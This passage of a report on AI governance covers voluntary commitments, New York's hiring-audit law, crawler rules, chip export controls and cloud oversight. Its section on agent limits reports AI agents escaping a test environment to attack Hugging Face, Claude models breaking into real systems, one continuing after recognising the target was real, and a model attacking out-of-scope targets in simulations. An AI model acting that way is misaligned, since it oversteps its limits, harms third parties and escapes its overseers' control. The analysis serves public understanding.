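Even a perfect score would not show that the promise made a difference, because the company might have done the same things anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The Forum may have helped its members comply, but they also build the most advanced models and employ the most people to write about safety, so they would probably have outscored the other companies even without it.

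A company can also withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But a company is most tempted to neglect safety when a race is close, so the new policy lets Anthropic continue in the situation where the old pledge would have mattered most.

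The most recent promises are in the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role in the industry and allow the public to verify them. Outside auditors could help with verification if they are allowed to publish their findings. If they report only to the company, the public would be no better able to verify its commitments than it was in 2023.

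### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is compulsory, but it gives employers wide discretion to decide whether it applies to them. It took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year for differences in results by race and sex. They must also publish the audit and notify applicants that they use the tool. Violations cost $500 to $1,500 a day.

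The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 35/50, or 0.7. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 satisfies the law by publishing that ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply.

For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of the law, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The researchers could not determine how many of the other employers had broken the law. Some might not use such tools, while others might have emailed their notices, be waiting for an auditor, or have decided that their software was exempt.

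Employers could easily claim an exemption because the law covers a tool only if they rely on its score alone, weight the score more than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. The study uses the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds nothing on an employer's website can't tell a breach from an exemption.

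The importer from the earlier sections could use the same escape if parliament let her decide whether her payment software counts as an AI agent. She could say that she approves every payment, when she only clicks "accept all" on a list each morning.

Employers also had a financial reason not to publish their audit results. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Publishing a low ratio would give evidence to people who might sue. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which may mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results kept them private.

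Nobody was well placed to catch them. *Null Compliance* reports that the law gave the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection no power to investigate on its own initiative, so enforcement depended on complaints. Applicants couldn't complain about software they didn't know about, and they had no right to sue under the law. The researchers knew of no complaints to the department when they published.

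The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work in December 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were not proven violations, but the difference suggests that closer inspection could have caught much more under the same law. Inspection also has limits, as the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to a notice from the Comptroller's office that the blog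 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

The European Union has given its enforcers stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, the broad models behind chatbots and agents. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So a model developer can't avoid scrutiny by publishing nothing, as a New York employer can. The Commission has held these powers for only a few months, too short a time to judge how well it will use them.

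### Asking crawlers to stay out

Websites have relied on a voluntary rule for much longer. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to list the pages they want crawlers to leave alone. Crawlers are programs that automatically collect web pages, and AI companies use them to gather training data and to look things up for users. The file does not block access, so a crawler can ignore it and fetch the pages anyway.

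In 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, tested whether Perplexity, an AI search service, obeyed robots.txt. It set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, forbade all crawling in their robots.txt files, and asked Perplexity what the sites contained. Perplexity answered in detail, according to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025). Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, which Perplexity disputed. OpenAI's ChatGPT stopped when it reached a robots.txt file that forbade crawling. Cloudflare sells tools that block crawlers, so it had an interest in showing that a request in robots.txt is not enough.

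A network provider such as Cloudflare can enforce a website owner's wishes because visitors reach the site through the provider's servers. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking known AI crawlers by default for new customers. This works well on crawlers that identify themselves honestly, but the provider has to recognise disguised ones from their behaviour and will sometimes block real visitors by mistake.

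### Limits set for AI agents

Developers also limit AI agents, either by giving them instructions or by cutting the test environment off from the outside world. Several of those limits failed in 2026, for different reasons.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment it intended to be isolated. Agents running on the models got out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, for about two and a half days. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. They had defeated OpenAI's technical barrier, so the incident is evidence that the barrier was inadequate as well as evidence against relying on agents to obey.

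California's Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these incidents itself, as IBTimes UK points out in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target, and had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic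 and an outside testing company.

| Model | Runs | What it did when there were signs that the target was real | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and carried on | Took login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was still in a simulation | Its harmful code ran on 15 real systems |
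| Internal research model | 1 | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped | Had already broken into one company's application |

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The company is judging its own products, but the facts support much of this view. The instructions said that there was no internet access and put no limits on where the models could look. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems were in scope. By the previous section's criteria, the rule was too unclear for the incidents to test whether the models would obey it.

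Misconfiguration is a weaker excuse for Opus 4.7, because its written reasoning shows that it recognised a real company's system in all four runs. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. A human tester who discovered this would be expected to stop and call someone.

Models broke into a real system in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But the review covered every run with possible internet access, and most of those presumably never led the model to a real company, so the ratio is weak evidence of how a model behaves once it finds one. In one of the six runs, the model stopped of its own accord. That model was the newest of the three involved. Anthropic noted that this fits the idea that more advanced models respond better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

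By contrast, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suggest that a more capable model can be more likely to overstep a limit. AISI ran OpenAI's models in full simulation, where no real system was at risk. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its task without being asked, and completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra's rate may be higher because it is better at completing the attack. AISI ran Astra without the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, so the 29.2% figure overstates the danger to ordinary users.

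### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on the allegations.

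The state makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems without permission and misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments. The second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, an activity that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe tests outweighs their social value.

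The deception claim shows how a voluntary promise can gain legal force. Nobody could have sued OpenAI just for breaking its commitments to the White House, but a company that falsely describes its safeguards may be liable for misleading people. The risk is that companies will respond by promising less, because a company that has never described its test environment is harder to sue for misleading people about it.

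OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Attorney General Bonta (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta disputes the last claim in his complaint, saying that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is right, even a state with subpoena power has had trouble finding out what happened.

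California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It has named two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and may add up to 100 more. The total depends mostly on what the court counts as one violation. The table shows four possible ways of counting, assuming both named defendants pay the full penalty for each violation. The million readers are hypothetical.

| One violation is | Number | Total penalty |
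|---|---|---|
| The whole Hugging Face attack | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each person who read a misleading safety statement | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

California sued Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon over misleading information about pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The trial court counted 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of a related false advertising law (*California v. Johnson & Johnson*, Justia). At $1,250 per violation, the penalties came to nearly $344 million. According to the legal blogger Tushnet (2022), the court treated every set of instructions and every marketing message as a separate violation, and charged half the amount the state asked for.

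The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that the court should have counted the consumers the company advertised to rather than its messages, because several messages can make up a single advertisement. An appeals court removed about $42 million but upheld the rest. The final fine of $302 million, reported in Bloomberg Law's *California Opposes Review of $302 Million J&J Pelvic Mesh Fine*, shows that small penalties can add up when a company sends hundreds of thousands of messages. It is less clear what the equivalent of a message would be for a company whose AI agents broke into other firms' computers.

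If the court counts incidents or agents, the penalties will hardly matter to OpenAI. A fine of $3.5 million would be tiny compared with the investment in leading AI companies. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, and about half of it involved OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could matter much more. For example, a judge might order OpenAI to stop testing certain models until independent engineers had inspected the test environment. The order would still be a stated rule, but it would be much more specific, and a judge could punish disobedience as contempt of court. Somebody would have to check that OpenAI complied, so an order that let inspectors in would be more useful than one that only told the company to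 be careful.

Judges don't grant injunctions automatically. The court in the Johnson & Johnson case refused one even though it found that the company had misled doctors. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, the refusal was consistent with the verdict because the litigation had already made the public aware of the risks. OpenAI could similarly argue that it has already improved its safeguards and that the public now knows about the Hugging Face attack.

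The state has also asked for disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up any profits it made through misconduct. In the deterrence formula from the previous section, this reduces the gain from breaking the rule without changing the fine. That gain is hard to calculate. A botched test earns nothing by itself, so the state would presumably have to show that OpenAI saved money or released a profitable model sooner by skimping on safety. An injunction is the more promising remedy because it doesn't depend on that calculation.

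### Disclosure, reputation and law

Stated rules and public pressure have changed what some companies do. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing its own test records, found signs of a problem, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By 24 July it had identified all three break-ins, and on 27 July it began notifying the affected organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, although the earliest break-ins dated back to April. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the break-ins might have stayed hidden.

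OpenAI also changed course. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It promised stronger controls on agents and more isolated test environments, and called the attack a "warning shot". A pause delays a product whatever the company's motive. OpenAI was under investigation and may have wanted to look responsible, but reputation is partly supposed to work by giving companies that motive.

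The companies responded quickly because the incidents embarrassed them and they had detailed records to search, but agents had already broken into other people's systems. A company with poor records or no public reputation to protect would be under much less pressure to investigate itself.

Local Law 144 had some effect too. At least 18 employers published audits they probably would not have published otherwise, and the law created a market for people who can test hiring software. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city department has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better inspection should catch more of the employers that ignore the law. It will do less about employers that have decided their tools aren't covered, unless the city also limits their freedom to make that decision.

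## Chips, factories and electricity

An employer in New York can decide that its hiring software falls outside the law, but a company that wants to train a leading AI model can't decide that it doesn't need chips. It needs thousands of them, along with a building to house them and as much electricity as a town. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name four properties that make compute easier to control than the other inputs to AI:

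- Detectability: large computing sites are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, needs 2,500 eight-chip servers at 10.2 kilowatts each, which comes to over 25 megawatts before cooling.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop everyone else from using it, if necessary by unplugging it.
- Quantifiability: inspectors can count chips, and each type of chip has a measurable speed.
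- Concentration: a few companies dominate several of the steps in making advanced chips.

Algorithms have almost none of these properties. Anyone can copy a published algorithm almost for free. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a data centre may be hidden underground or inside another industrial site, and that even when one is visible, outsiders can tell little about the models running inside it. It is therefore much easier for a regulator to find out who is able to train a large model than who is training one.

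### From lithography machine to server

The supply chain starts with ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced chips. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor), and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Nvidia designs most of the processors. Companies such as Supermicro and Dell build the processors into servers, which they sell to data centres, often through distributors.

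Nvidia's lead in AI chip design may not last. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100s, double the previous quarter's total. A rule that applied only to Nvidia would miss those chips. TSMC manufactures both Nvidia's chips and Google's, so a rule that applied to TSMC would cover both.

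Controls at the start of the supply chain take longer to have an effect. A ban on selling chips disrupts this month's orders, whereas a ban on selling lithography machines reduces the number of chips that factories can make years later. Because the machines need regular maintenance, the supplier also keeps some power over them after the sale, which a chipmaker ordinarily lacks. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. An earlier version would have banned servicing altogether.

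### How an export control works

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls in five stages:

1. Classification: the exporter works out whether the rules cover the chip. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest category starts at 4,800.
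2. Licence: the exporter tells BIS who will receive the chips and why. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.
3. Shipment: the exporter declares the buyer and destination, and customs officers can stop goods that don't match their papers.
4. End-use check: officials visit the buyer to see whether the chips are there and who is using them.
5. Penalty: BIS can fine a company or put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members need a licence to obtain American exports. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges.

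A licence can set the quantity and terms of a sale as well as allow or forbid it. In January 2026 BIS began deciding case by case whether companies could sell China two fairly advanced chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. By May, companies had filed 54 applications to sell over 3.4 million of them. The government had approved 21 applications, covering 879,868 chips, and refused one. It had returned nine without review and was still considering the other 23. The Russian technology site iXBT reported these figures, which come from a House committee, in *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026).

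None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. China also makes its companies seek approval before they import Nvidia chips, so American permission is not enough to complete a sale. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

The US government also had a financial reason to approve more of these sales, much as a private gatekeeper has a reason to keep a paying client. President Trump said the country would receive 25%, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Congress has been trying to limit the president's discretion. By early December its leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports. The act would block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

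### How many chips reach China illegally

Estimates of how many controlled chips are smuggled into China have risen sharply. In 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a best guess that smugglers would get hundreds, or perhaps the low thousands, into the country that year (CNAS, 2023). A later working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated about 140,000 for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025).

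Part of CNAS's evidence came from 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Listings that gave stock figures averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual cards, implying a total of around 100,000 H100s. Sellers can exaggerate their stock or advertise the same chips twice, and CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. Indictments and news reports pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. The report's median estimate, which allows for undetected smuggling, is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, partly because the share of smuggling that goes undetected is largely a matter of judgement.

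The research company SemiAnalysis estimates that China obtained over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause of Jensen Huang's departure* divided this by the power rating of a single chip to get 1.5 million Blackwell B200s or 2.1 million H200s. But a whole H100 server uses nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes the rest of the server, the total would be closer to 1.2 million chips.

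Customs records provide a separate check on estimates of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade figures from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons, but $3.2 billion is a large gap to explain that way. Investigators can trace only far smaller amounts. C4ADS, an American non-profit, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. Large-scale smuggling is very likely, but the evidence isn't enough to tell whether the total is nearer 300,000 chips or over a million.

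### Prosecutions

American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations, according to a government statement summarised in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips to China* describes a Houston network that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with a made-up brand's. Its owner had already pleaded guilty, and the government seized over $50 million in hardware and cash, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. The table compares that case with three others that Diario TI and Tom's Hardware describe. Apart from the guilty plea, these are allegations.

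| Place and date | Goods involved | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|
| Houston, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips | False labels and shipping records |
| New York, March 2026 | At least $510 million of servers sent to China in a few weeks | Replica servers to deceive inspectors |
| California, October 2026 | Over $300 million of servers | False end-user documents and shipment through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore |
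| Taiwan | 130 servers, of which 74 reached China | Shell companies, forged documents and a false destination, Japan |

The replica servers are the most worrying detail because an end-use check is supposed to catch lies that got past earlier stages. Inspectors who only count boxes will not detect replicas, so they need to match serial numbers, switch machines on and arrive unannounced.

More informants would also help by raising the chance of detection, which is the weak part of the deterrence formula when a shipment passes through several countries. The Senate has passed a bill to pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes closing some smuggling routes beforehand by certifying distributors and requiring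 exporters to use approved shipping companies.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. BIS began investigating possible diversion of the chips to China in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. Nvidia did so well before any official blacklisting, which shows how quickly a private supplier can act.

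But the refusal may have had little effect. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia argued that the Commerce Department had given permission.

The department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, according to Reuters' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). These were its first additions since October 2025. The Trump administration had held off listing more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. Officials could have acted much earlier but had a diplomatic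 reason to wait.

The listing may also have a gap. Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, says the department left out a provision that extends American rules to foreign-made products, according to Head Topics' *US-Sanktionen*. This could matter a great deal because most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. McGuire says the listing has no effect, but that may go too far, since other export rules may still cover some of those chips.

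Megaspeed says it complies with the law, and the government has not announced charges against it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. He blamed a supply chain that extends to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said he had not told Nvidia's board about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. A company that checks only its direct customers will lose track of chips after the first resale, even without a conflict of interest like that.

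### Enforcement built into the chip

A chip that could prove its location would make resale easier to trace. In the most demanding proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. The server checks the signature and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of t milliseconds limits the distance d in kilometres:

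d ≤ 300 × t / 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would take over 17 milliseconds to answer.

The test can prove that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because a slow network also delays replies. A smuggler could switch off the connection, and a thief who extracted the key could use another machine to answer for the chip. Inspectors would need to check in person on chips that reply slowly or not at all. The test also can't show who is using a chip remotely. The Vanguard USA reported that BIS addressed that problem separately in November 2026, with a rule that also requires licences for five more countries.

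Nvidia and its trade association have given different impressions of whether chip tracking is practical. The association called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but at the end of November it said it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track the location of its processors for government audits. That makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible, although software may be easier to spoof than a key in the hardware.

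The Chip Security Act is not yet law. The version that a House committee passed 42–0 in March did not require location tracking or remote disabling, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the defence bill too. Eastland reports that it would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

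*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the March text accepted "periodic" inspections as one option and gave the department up to a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the objection to predictable inspections is good, particularly given the replica servers.

Other proposals would let a chip enforce a rule itself. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting the connections between chips, so that each chip would work normally but thousands could not be combined to train a large model. They also consider chips that authorities could disable remotely, and training runs that could start only if several parties consented. Some of these ideas still need fundamental research. A remote off switch would also be a valuable target for hackers, who could use it to shut down law-abiding data centres.

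### Have the controls worked?

Defenders of the controls can point to a large difference in computing power. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any. Assuming no smuggling is unrealistic, but China's total is small even with smuggled and rented chips included. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, an estimate meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. At its recent rate, Broadcom ships that much computing power in Google's chips in a little over four months.

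Critics argue that the controls have helped China build its own industry. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, and took 28% of the market. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that Nvidia's shipments fell by 44%, leaving it with 34%. Huang says the policy has given Huawei a market worth $50 billion. But Beijing was already promoting domestic chips, so the controls can't account for the whole shift.

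Market share is also a poor measure of quality. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies two remaining obstacles for Chinese chips: export controls on chipmaking equipment, which raise the cost of mass production, and unreliable software. Epoch expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. The demand for smuggled chips supports this view. China may eventually overcome both obstacles. CNAS cites a Reuters report that China has apparently built a prototype of the kind of lithography machine that only ASML sells.

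So far, the controls seem to have slowed China's access to compute without cutting it off. They are probably more useful for delaying a country by a few years than for permanently denying it the technology, and they encourage it to develop substitutes.

### Electricity and the grid

Electricity is a second physical leverage point. A data centre needs building permission and a grid connection, and its operator can't quickly move it abroad. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. The utility that serves such a site already measures its consumption and can disconnect it.

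Texas has given its utilities some of the powers that this kind of enforcement would need, although it did so to keep the grid reliable. Senate Bill 6, a state law passed in 2025, requires utilities to have a way to cut power to new users with a demand of 75 megawatts or more when the grid runs short. A regulator could use the same arrangements to refuse or interrupt power to a company that was training a model illegally.

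A pause on new grid connections would be much less precise. It would delay a data centre that stores hospital records along with one that trains AI models, while companies with existing connections could carry on. It might strengthen the largest AI companies by keeping new competitors out. Developers can avoid the grid by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines, which involves different suppliers and permits. Utilities can enforce a rule about a particular building fairly well, but they need someone else to tell them what is happening inside it.

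### When less hardware is enough

Chip controls become less effective if developers can do the same work with less hardware. Suppose a model takes 20,000 chips to train today, and better algorithms halve the requirement each year. After three years, 2,500 chips would be enough. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. If this continues, the chips sold per quarter will provide 16 times as much computing power in three years, and many more companies will be able to train such a model. A legal threshold that covers only the leading developers today could then cover hundreds of ordinary businesses. If the government raises the threshold to exempt them, it could miss dangerous models.

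Better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips, so compute may continue to determine who builds the most advanced models. Controlling compute gives much less protection against a capability that becomes dangerous at a fixed level, because training will eventually become cheap enough for many people to reach that level.

Developers might also spread training over many sites. Fifty sites with 400 chips each would use about half a megawatt apiece, making them much less conspicuous than a single 25-megawatt site. But the chips must regularly exchange updates to the model, and connections between cities are far slower than those inside a building. Sastry and colleagues warn that if this kind of training becomes practical, it could make large projects harder to detect. The developer would still have to obtain 20,000 chips, so sales records could reveal the project even if satellite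 images and electricity bills did not.

Small models are the hardest to control through hardware because some specialised systems need little compute to train, and people can run small open-weight models on ordinary computers, including ones they have hijacked. Controlling every laptop would place an enormous burden on innocent users. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from the controls.

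### Which rules chip controls can enforce

Chips are a good leverage point for rules about who may train large-scale AI. Suppose parliament requires a licence for any training run that would need at least 10,000 advanced chips for several months. Chipmakers could report large orders, inspectors could compare the orders with the list of licence holders, and the government could stop further deliveries to a company that had no licence. The company would struggle to get that many chips secretly from elsewhere, even with smugglers' help.

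The same controls could do almost nothing to stop the importer's agent, which keeps paying a fraudulent supplier. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a large trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and the importer shares those chips with many other customers. The data centre may have bought them years ago, so blocking its next delivery would not stop the payments. Cutting its electricity would stop them, but would also shut down every other customer. The company that operates the server could stop her agent without affecting the others.

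## Cloud access

The cloud provider that hosts the importer's agent might also be renting thousands of chips to a customer that is training a model without a licence. The provider has that customer's name, its bills and a constant stream of data from the hardware, which is usually more than a regulator has. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to take on four roles:

- Securing systems: the provider protects its buildings, hardware and networks, so that thieves can't copy a model's weights and attackers can't shut down AI services that many businesses rely on.
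- Keeping records: it stores basic facts about who used how much compute, which helps investigators trace an incident to a real person afterwards.
- Verifying customers: it checks who they are and some facts about their work, such as whether a model that needs a licence has one.
- Enforcing rules: it limits, refuses or ends access when a customer breaks them.

Providers already secure their buildings and keep billing records for commercial reasons. They have much less reason to question a customer who pays on time, so a legal duty would matter most for verification and enforcement. Enforcement also depends on the other roles, because a provider that doesn't know three accounts belong to the same developer may close one and leave the other two running.

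Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate matter. A provider could keep records and hand them over only when the law required it, which would be less intrusive than sending the authorities every customer's usage.

### What a provider can see

A provider can work out roughly how much compute a customer used from the bill. Let N be the number of chips, S the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, t the time in seconds, and u the share of the peak speed that the customer achieved. The total number of operations is

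C = N × S × t × u

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 30 days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the customer could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The repealed US executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about 40 times as many. The provider could tell from the invoice that this rental was too small for a reportable run.

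Hardware data also gives clues about the type of work being done. A large training run typically keeps all its chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Inference, or running a finished model for users, tends to occupy smaller groups of chips and to rise and fall with demand. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably develop ways to classify these workloads, but they list evasion as an open problem. A developer could disguise a training run by slowing it down or adding pauses, though it would pay rent on the idle chips. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, is hard to classify even when nobody is trying to disguise it, because much of the training consists of inference.

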